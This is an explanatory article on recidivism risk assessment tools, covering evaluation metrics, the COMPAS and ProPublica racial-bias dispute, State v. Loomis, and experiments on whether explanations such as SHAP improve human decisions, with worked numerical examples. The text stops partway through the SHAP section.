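# Explainable AI for Recidivism Risk Assessment, and Whether Explanations Improve Human Decisions

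## Risk scores, explanations and how aided decisions are measured

Recidivism is when a person who has already been through the criminal justice system commits another offence. Courts, parole boards and prisons estimate the chance of it with risk assessment tools, which are formulas or models that turn facts about a person into a score. Explainable AI is research into ways of showing how a model reached its output. In risk assessment, it aims to show the judge or prison officer which facts about the person produced the score. Since about 2019, researchers have run experiments to test whether people who see these explanations make better decisions than people who see only the score.

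### What the tools take in and put out

A typical tool takes a short list of recorded facts, such as age, current charges, criminal history and sometimes employment, and produces a probability or a points total. Staff then convert that result into a category such as low or high risk.

Different officials use risk scores at different stages of a case. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the tool estimates the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that American jails take in more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and that a judge usually has a few minutes for each case. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) write in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* that a score can influence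 whether someone is sentenced to prison, for how long, and under what restrictions. Parole boards consult scores when deciding whether to release people early. Prisons use related tools to assign security levels, and Daily Press (2026) reported in *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* that Michigan is piloting one in selected men's prisons.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that most deployed tools use older statistical techniques rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, uses nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, which fits one weight per factor to past outcomes, and to have been rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner publishes little about how it works, also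 seems to be close to a weighted sum. The only deployed machine-learning tool the review identified was at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

One likely reason is that a criminal record comes down to a handful of numbers, which gives complex models little to work with. Machine learning helps most with data such as images or text, where a great many inputs interact in intricate ways. Simulations comparing the two approaches on crime data have given mixed results. Agencies may also have avoided complex models because they are opaque. In many courtrooms, then, the score to be explained is a short sum. Desmarais and colleagues note that most widely used pretrial tools publish their items and scoring rules.

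### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Developers cannot observe reoffending directly, so they use a recorded event in its place, usually a new arrest or conviction within a set period, though many crimes never lead to either.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how often violent crimes lead to arrest. They used incidents with one offender and one victim that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Averaged across states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. For simple assault, the share was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. These shares are probably upper bounds because they exclude unreported crimes. A tool trained on arrests will therefore greatly underestimate some people's risk of reoffending, and the researchers give sex offenders as an example.

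The direction of the racial distortion depends on the offence. Minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police have wide discretion over whom to stop. In the violent-crime data, however, police made arrests in 56% of incidents with White offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders, largely because forces that dealt with more Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that members of a group with a higher arrest rate are more likely to be rearrested, but not necessarily more likely to reoffend.

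The "accuracy" of a tool, or of a person who uses it, nearly always means accuracy at predicting the recorded event. Explanations are also limited by what is recorded. An explanation can show that four earlier arrests raised a score, but not how far those arrests reflect the person's conduct or policing.

### Measuring a prediction

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading when the outcome is rare. According to Desmarais and colleagues, typically no more than 3% of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime. A tool that predicted no violent rearrest for everyone would then be right at least 97% of the time, but it wouldn't help a judge distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Researchers therefore use other measures.

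The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high risk. If 100 released people do not reoffend and the tool had labelled 30 of them high risk, the rate is 30%. If an agency raises the threshold for "high risk" from a 20% to a 50% predicted chance of reoffending, the rate falls, but the tool misses more of the people who do reoffend. Choosing the threshold requires a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

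The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two reoffenders score 7 and 4, and two non-reoffenders score 5 and 2. The tool correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender and gets one wrong (the 4 against the 5), so its AUC is 0.75.

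Deployed tools seldom do better than this toy example. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. Small studies and those co-written by a tool's developers typically reported higher AUCs. Although the ranges are similar, the pretrial review describes its results as "good to excellent" and the sentencing review describes its results as "poor to moderate". There is no agreed scale for these labels. It may be more useful to remember that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the wrong person as higher risk in about three pairs out of ten.

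Calibration is a match between stated and actual rates. If a tool gives each of 100 people a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10 of them should reoffend. A good AUC does not guarantee this. A tool that assigned 90% to every future reoffender and 80% to everyone else would have a perfect AUC of 1 while absurdly overstating the danger from the second group. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration at all. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for sexual offending, and in one of them it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. (Researchers also speak of calibrated users, meaning people who rely on a tool about as much as its accuracy deserves.)

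The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, and some experimenters pay participants according to it. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over cases, with reoffending counted as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the person reoffends, because (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and 0.49 if the person does not. A participant who forecast 70% for two people, only one of whom reoffended, would average 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a participant who answered 50% both times.

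### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read in full and calculate by hand. The Public Safety Assessment qualifies because anyone with the scoring sheet and the defendant's record can recompute the score. A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain the output of a model that has already been built. People usually rely on one when the model is too complex to read or its owner keeps it secret. Post-hoc explanations often approximate the model, so they can misdescribe it.

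Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a whole model, for example by ranking the factors that matter most across everyone it scores. A local explanation describes one score, for example that a man's risk came out high mainly because he is 19 and has four earlier arrests. Judges decide about one person at a time, and the best-known post-hoc methods can give them local explanations. These methods include SHAP and LIME (which give each input a share of the score), anchors (if-then rules that nearly guarantee the prediction) and counterfactuals (small changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction).

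### Why an explanation should help

Supporters of explanations point out that a score alone gives its reader nothing to check. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that reasons let the person responsible for a decision see when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it, for instance when the reasons make no sense. If a clerk has entered the same arrest twice, a reader can't tell from a score of 8 out of 10, but could notice the error if the explanation says "five prior arrests" and the file lists four.

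The reasons behind a score might also expose bias. A judge who learns that a score rests mostly on minor drug arrests in a heavily policed district can give it less weight. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) show users the model's possible ethnic bias more directly, in a chart they see as they decide.

Judges also have information that the tools lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos, neither of which appears in the recorded inputs. To combine such information with a score, a judge needs some idea of what the score already covers. For example, if a defendant missed two court dates while in hospital, the judge can correct for this only if they know that missed dates raised the score, and roughly by how much.

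Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve the expected result of a decision. A method computes the explanation from the facts of the case and the model's prediction, so it adds no new information. They prove that an ideal reasoner who has the facts and the prediction, and knows how both relate to outcomes, gains nothing from the explanation. Any benefit has to come from the limits of real people, who cannot work out everything that a case file implies. Judges with a few minutes per file are far from ideal reasoners, so explanations could still help them, as supporters argue. But that is a claim about human psychology, and only experiments can test it.

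### Three conditions

To test both whether a tool helps and whether its explanation adds anything, an experiment needs people to decide under three conditions: alone, with an unexplained score, and with an explained score. Daish and colleagues had 48 non-experts grant or deny parole under all three, using a one-line AI recommendation as the unexplained aid and adding the bias chart as the explanation. The order of the conditions varied between participants so that practice would not favour any one of them.

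Researchers have often left out the comparison with an unexplained score, so explanations get credit for gains that the score alone may have produced. Suppose people reach 60% accuracy alone and 66% with an explained score. If they would also have reached 66% with an unexplained score, the explanation contributed nothing, and if they would have reached 68%, it did harm. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies that had reported gains over unaided people. In one of them, participants guessed people's income bracket with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with AI help, while the AI alone reached 75%. Copying the AI more often would produce that kind of gain without any understanding.

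Recent studies still have this problem. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) uses language models as stand-ins for human participants. In its test of reliance, the control prompt omits the AI's prediction while the other prompts include both a prediction and an explanation, so any difference from the control mixes the effects of the two. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare prediction with three styles of written explanation among 320 people. It had no unaided group, so its design isolates the effect of the explanation but cannot show whether the AI helped at all.

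A comparison of the three conditions should also include the accuracy of the tool alone on the same cases, which can be measured without participants. Complementary performance means that a person and a tool together do better than either does alone. None of the studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated showed it. In several, the AI was so much more accurate than people that they had little to add. On fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI scored 87% and people scored 51%. There is more room for complementary performance in recidivism prediction, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that lay people in laboratory studies have sometimes matched the tools and sometimes done worse.

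### When a person with a tool beats the tool

Over-reliance is following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. How often people follow a tool overall is a poor measure of either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a user who follows it in 66.7% of cases. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the user overrides only wrong predictions, but 33.3% if the user overrides only correct ones.

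It is therefore necessary to count the two kinds of case separately. Let the tool be right with probability p. Let the user follow right predictions with probability r and reject wrong ones with probability w. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction yields the right one, so the user ends up correct in two ways: by following when the tool is right, which happens in a share pr of all cases, and by rejecting when it is wrong, in a share (1 − p)w. Hence

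joint accuracy = pr + (1 − p)w.

The tool alone scores p. The pair beats it when pr + (1 − p)w > p. Subtracting pr from both sides gives (1 − p)w > p(1 − r), which says that the errors the user repairs must outnumber the errors the user introduces. As long as the user rejects at least some right predictions and the tool is sometimes wrong, dividing gives

w / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p).

To be more accurate than the tool alone, a user must reject wrong predictions at a higher rate than right ones, and the ratio of the two rates must exceed the odds that the tool is correct. For a tool that is right 69% of the time, those odds are 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2. In 100 cases, a user who rejects a tenth of the 69 right predictions introduces about 7 errors, and must reject about 7 of the 31 wrong predictions to break even. The ratio needed to break even rises to 3 at 75% accuracy and 9 at 90%. A user who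 overrides at random has a ratio of 1, and so does worse than any tool that is right more than half the time.

Real users can fall well short of the ratio they need. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. In one condition, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. The formula gives a joint accuracy of about 62% and a ratio of 1.4, less than half of what they needed. In another condition, participants followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. Their joint accuracy was higher, at about 67%, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

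As that second result suggests, a gain in accuracy from explanations may only mean that people followed the tool more often, whether it was right or wrong. Such deference can raise their accuracy towards the tool's own level, but not above it. To do better than the tool, people need explanations that help them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people on product reviews and law-school admission questions and found mostly deference. Compared with a display of the AI's confidence, explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. Marusich and colleagues found much the same six years later with explanations written by a language model.

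The rates r and w measure agreement, which can occur without influence. A participant who would have predicted a new arrest anyway still counts as following a tool that predicts one, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions against inferring reliance from cases where a person's first judgement matches the advice. Some experimenters therefore ask for one judgement before showing the prediction and another after, then check who changed their mind. The formula for joint accuracy holds with or without the first judgement, because it uses only the final answers.

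## COMPAS: working out what drives a secret score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is probably the risk assessment tool that outsiders have debated most. Its owner keeps the formula's weights secret, but in 2016 reporters published thousands of COMPAS scores from a Florida county. Researchers have since used them to test the tool and infer what affects its scores.

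### From questionnaire to score

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which staff complete from interviews and criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software then produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

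The calculation has three steps, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. The software combines related items into subscales, such as history of violence. It then adds up the subscales and two ages, each with its own weight, to get a raw score. Finally it ranks the raw score against a local population. A score of 10 therefore puts someone in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group, and says nothing directly about the chance of a new arrest. For violent offences, Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the raw score in roughly this form:

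raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide lists the items in each subscale but omits the weights and the rule for combining items. In 2016, Northpointe gave ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, the basics of the formula, including its use of education and employment. The company withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

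Sources disagree even on how many questionnaire items affect the scores. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk score has six inputs and describes most of the 137 items as "needs factors", which help staff plan treatment and support. Rudin and her co-authors count up to 26 items behind the violence score. The two figures may be compatible if Equivant counts a whole subscale as one input.

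### The Broward County analysis

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistake about Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They obtained the scores through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters matched people to county criminal records by name and date of birth, and found matching errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly selected cases. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people scored before trial. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

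The table gives the results by race, with the first two rows worked out from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: medium or high score among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low score among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
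| New arrest among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe stressed the kind of comparison in the last row, where a medium or high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. The company therefore considered the scores equally predictive. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

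Both findings are correct because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Of every 100 Black defendants, 59 had a medium or high score. Of those 59, 37 (63%) were arrested again and 22 were not. Those 22 made up 45% of the 49 Black defendants who had no new arrest. Of every 100 White defendants, 35 had a medium or high score, and a similar share of them, about 60%, were arrested again. The other 14 made up only 23% of the 61 White defendants who had no new arrest.

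The conflict arises because the two groups have different arrest rates. If Northpointe changed the tool to give a medium or high score to 60% of people with a future arrest and 30% of people without one in both groups, the false positive rates would be equal. At Broward's arrest rates, however, the label would be right for 68% of the Black defendants who received it and 56% of the White defendants. As long as the arrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, equalising one measure generally makes the other unequal. Since arrests reflect policing as well as conduct, the gap in arrest rates may partly result from where police look.

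The dataset also contains an error that affects Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its cut-off date wrongly and so kept too many reoffenders. Correcting the error lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates hardly change, but the figures in the last row of the table, which Northpointe relies on, vary with the share of reoffenders and are probably too high.

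### Inferring the formula from the scores

Unequal error rates do not show whether the calculation uses race or something closely tied to it. ProPublica investigated this with a logistic regression that predicted who received a medium or high score, controlling for sex, broad age band, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to receive such a score.

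Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that this result rests on a mistaken assumption about how COMPAS treats age. In Northpointe's published formula, every term except the two ages can only raise the score. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no points on any subscale, and should reflect age alone. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the bottom edge of the points, which let them work out the contribution of age without knowing the other weights.

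If the published formula were exact, that edge would be a straight line, but in the Broward data it bends. For the violence score, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.205 up to age 22, by 0.070 from then until about 34, and by 0.026 after 48. By these estimates, the six years between 18 and 24 reduce the score by about 0.92, while the 22 years between 48 and 70 reduce it by about 0.57.

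This matters for ProPublica's regression because it sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, although COMPAS gives them very different scores. If Black defendants tend to be younger within each band, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race. Black defendants were younger overall. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), a preprint of the same paper, gives a median age at assessment of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants.

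Rudin and her co-authors next subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to use criminal history to predict what remained. They used several machine-learning methods flexible enough to pick up complicated patterns, but the predictions were poor, so they concluded that the score depends only weakly on criminal history. Adding race barely helped. With the best method, it reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506 points on the raw scale. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

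That last step is less secure than the age curve. The Broward data lack the 12 questions on education and work and the 10 on substance abuse. The researchers reasoned that answers to these questions would correlate strongly with race, so they used race in their place to test indirectly for the questions' influence. The age curve also relies on the assumption that at most ages somebody in the data scored zero on all the missing questions, but a smooth lower edge with few stray points gives that assumption some support.

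None of this affects the false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated without modeling the formula. Rudin and her co-authors address those separately in the preprint, where they tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. They write in the abstract that such a rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, but the gap for COMPAS is about 21 points, so age alone would explain perhaps half of it. They suggest that age and criminal history together could account for the rest.

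Northpointe answered the paper through two of its staff, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the equation in the guide a "clearly informal description" and said that how the company transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. This comes close to conceding that the score depends nonlinearly on age. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges.

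The second objection had some merit. When Rudin and her colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer link to criminal history began to appear, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal it fully. Their finding about age has therefore held up better than their finding about criminal history. Northpointe also described COMPAS in its reply as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. Rudin and her colleagues questioned why anyone needs to keep such a model secret, as part of their wider case for models that anyone can read.

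### Lay people and a two-factor rule

If the formula is a fairly ordinary weighted sum, other people should be able to match it. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, drawn from a pool of 1,000. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

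The average participant was right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A simple classifier they built using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel concluded that the entire use of such tools in courtrooms "should be called into question".

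Equivant drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a tie with a crowd counted in the tool's favour because pooling many judgements is a well-known way to improve predictions. A judge normally decides alone, which makes the 62% figure for individuals more relevant. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-factor rule on the same data, which would overstate the rule's accuracy.

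The crowd and COMPAS often disagreed despite their similar accuracy. Dartmouth reports that they made the same prediction for 69.2% of the defendants. Because each prediction was a yes or no, this figure and the two accuracy rates determine how often both, only one, or neither was right. Out of every 100 defendants, both were right for roughly 51, only the crowd for 16, only COMPAS for 15, and neither for 18. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 82% of the time. No one has that knowledge, but the figure gives an idea of how much room there is for complementary performance on these cases.

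Other researchers doubted that people match statistical models. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the original responses and found that models did better than people when he compared the quality of their probability estimates instead of their yes-or-no answers. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, ran new experiments. They suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy by showing people only the most useful facts, telling them after each case whether they were right, and using a group in which nearly half reoffended.

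Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, who chose a probability on a 30-point scale and earned a bonus based on their Brier score. Two of the four sets of cases came from Broward County, one for predicting any new arrest and the other for predicting violent rearrest. The other two came from other states and included scores from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used questionnaire. The researchers randomly chose which participants received feedback after each case. For the LSI-R sets, they also randomly assigned participants to see either a short description or a fuller one covering ten risk factors, such as employment and substance use.

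The original result was replicated in the first set. With feedback, participants reached 64% accuracy by their last ten cases, against 65% for COMPAS. Without feedback, they reached 62%. A logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same few facts reached 68%. They trained it on 6,214 other defendants, so Equivant's worry about testing on the training data does not apply.

The tools did better in the other three sets, where fewer people reoffended. Only 11% of the Broward defendants had a new arrest for violence. Participants who received feedback were right 83% of the time on this outcome, and those without feedback only 60%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but predicting no violence for anyone would have done equally well. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told participants the true rate, yet those without feedback still predicted far too much violence. *Applying the Rules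 of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* gives the same tendency as a reason for courts to hear statistical evidence, since people naturally assume that somebody with a recent history of violence will probably be violent again, when most such people are not.

Fuller descriptions widened the gap in another way. Lin and colleagues measured the share of all reoffenders who appeared in the half of the group ranked as riskiest. A random ranking would capture 50%. In the LSI-R set where 9% reoffended, participants with the fuller descriptions and no feedback captured 58%, the LSI-R captured 74% and the researchers' own model 80%. In the set where 29% reoffended, the figures were closer, at 57%, 62% and 66%. Participants failed to use the extra facts and did about as well as they had with the short descriptions, while the statistical model improved.

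Judges work in conditions closer to the harder versions of the task, because they have long case files and seldom learn what happened to the people they released. The results therefore give courts a reason to consult a tool, but not to prefer COMPAS over a simpler one, since a regression on a few public facts predicted both Broward outcomes at least as well. The error in ProPublica's file also contributed to the near-even split between reoffenders and others in the original experiment.

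The participants in both studies worked without seeing any score, so their results describe only the unaided condition.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of the formula in the same year that ProPublica published its analysis. In 2013, police in La Crosse County had arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. His sentencing report contained COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

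Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal records behind them, but he could not see how COMPAS weighted those facts or turned them into a score. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued in a brief to the court that this secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging the tool's scientific validity, and so violated the right to due process. Rosenberg also objected that COMPAS took gender into account.

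The court ruled unanimously against Loomis in July 2016. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* quotes the central holding, that considering a COMPAS score does not violate due process "if used properly". The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence, so the score had not decided the outcome. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

Judges may use the score only in fairly narrow ways. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the relevant paragraphs. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to enforce because a judge who decides that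 supervision in the community would be unsafe has more or less decided on prison, and only the judge knows how much the score contributed.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. Under Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the warning must tell judges that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
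- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

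Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited ProPublica's investigation, then less than two months old.

A warning of this kind may make a judge more cautious in general, but it doesn't help with the case at hand. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and her colleagues quote in their later article, observed that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. The court relied on judges to weigh the score against everything else, yet the score omits facts a judge might expect it to cover. For instance, COMPAS's two recidivism scores leave out the current charge, so a judge who assumes that a low score already reflects a kidnapping charge will underestimate the danger. Northpointe replied that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic, but that access does not help the defendant.

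### The limits of reconstruction

Anyone with COMPAS scores and outcomes can calculate error rates by race, or test whether a simpler rule predicts as well, without access to the formula. Outsiders can also show that a published description of the formula is wrong or incomplete, as Rudin, Wang and Coker did with the description of the score as depending linearly on age.

Recovering the actual weights is much harder, because the public data lack many of the inputs. Several teams have trained a second model to predict COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data, then used that model to infer how COMPAS works. Suppose COMPAS adds points for unemployment, and young defendants are more often unemployed. A model trained on age but not employment will attribute those points to youth. Its predictions may closely match the COMPAS scores even though the explanation drawn from it is wrong. Rudin and her co-authors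 criticize ProPublica's regression and two academic reconstructions on these grounds. Their own method avoids part of the problem by isolating one term at a time, but they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

In a separate analysis, Rudin, Aaron Fisher and Francesca Dominici expressed this uncertainty as a range. They considered all the models of a given type that closely approximate COMPAS, rather than only the best one, and looked for those that depend most and least on race. Any degree of dependence between the two is compatible with the scores.

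Individual scores are even harder to explain from outside. One man in the Broward data received the lowest possible violence score despite 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery. Rudin and her co-authors suspect someone entered his record wrongly or left it out, but they cannot rule out that COMPAS worked as designed and gave his record little weight.

A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case the preprint describes, after staff had entered wrong information in his COMPAS assessment. He found the error too late and could not get the decision changed. To do so, he had to show that the error had affected his score, and for that he needed the formula.

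## Tracing one score to its inputs with SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactuals

Rerunning COMPAS with the wrong answer corrected would have shown Glenn Rodríguez how that answer affected his score, even without the formula. SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactual search automate this kind of test. They feed altered versions of a person's record to the model and summarise the outputs in a short statement about that person's score. The methods use different alterations and summarise the results differently, so they can produce different explanations for the same score.

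An invented model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts the chance of a new arrest from whether a defendant is young and whether the defendant has a long record:

| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Young | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The model predicts 0.90 for the defendant because he is young and has a long record. Youth adds 0.20 to the prediction for someone with a short record but 0.40 for someone with a long one, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the 0.90 comes from youth.

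### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain or cost among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction for a reference group.

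SHAP starts from the model's average prediction for the group, which is the best guess before knowing anything about the defendant. It then reveals the defendant's traits one at a time. After each step, it averages the model's predictions again, holding the revealed traits at the defendant's values and filling in the others from members of the group. Each trait gets credit for the change it causes in the average. Because that credit depends on the order in which traits are revealed, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

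Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the traits in the set S are known. With M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

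Suppose that half the reference group is young and half has a long record, and that the two traits are independent. All four types of people are then equally common, and the average prediction is 0.50. If only the defendant's youth is known, the average is halfway between 0.40 and 0.90, or 0.65. If only his record is known, it is halfway between 0.50 and 0.90, or 0.70. The shares follow:

| Order | Credit to youth | Credit to record |
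|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
| Record first | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The two shares add up to 0.40, the gap between the average of 0.50 and the defendant's 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. But Shapley values are unique in this way only once it is settled what it means for an input to be unknown, including which group supplies the missing values.

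The number of sets doubles with every added input. Seven inputs give 128 sets, which a computer handles easily, but 30 inputs give more than a billion, so for larger models the software estimates the shares from a sample of the sets.

### How the reference group changes the main reason

Now suppose that 80% of the reference group have long records, and half are still young. The average prediction rises to 0.62. Knowing only that the defendant is young gives 0.80, and knowing only his record gives 0.70 as before. The same calculation now puts youth first:

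| | 50% have long records | 80% have long records |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Share of youth | 0.175 | 0.19 |
| Share of long record | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Defendant's prediction | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model and the defendant are unchanged, but the main reason for his score has switched from his record to his age.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that SHAP values computed against a group are the average of the values from comparing the person with each member in turn, which helps to explain the switch. Compared with an older person with a long record, the defendant differs only in his youth, which gets all of the 0.40 gap. Compared with a young person with a short record, he differs only in his record, which gets all of the 0.50 gap. Compared with an older person with a short record, he differs in both, and youth gets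 0.30 and the record 0.40. In the second group, 80% of people also have a long record, so comparisons with them add nothing to the SHAP value of his record. Young people with short records and older people with short records each make up 10% of the group, so the value for his record is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.09.

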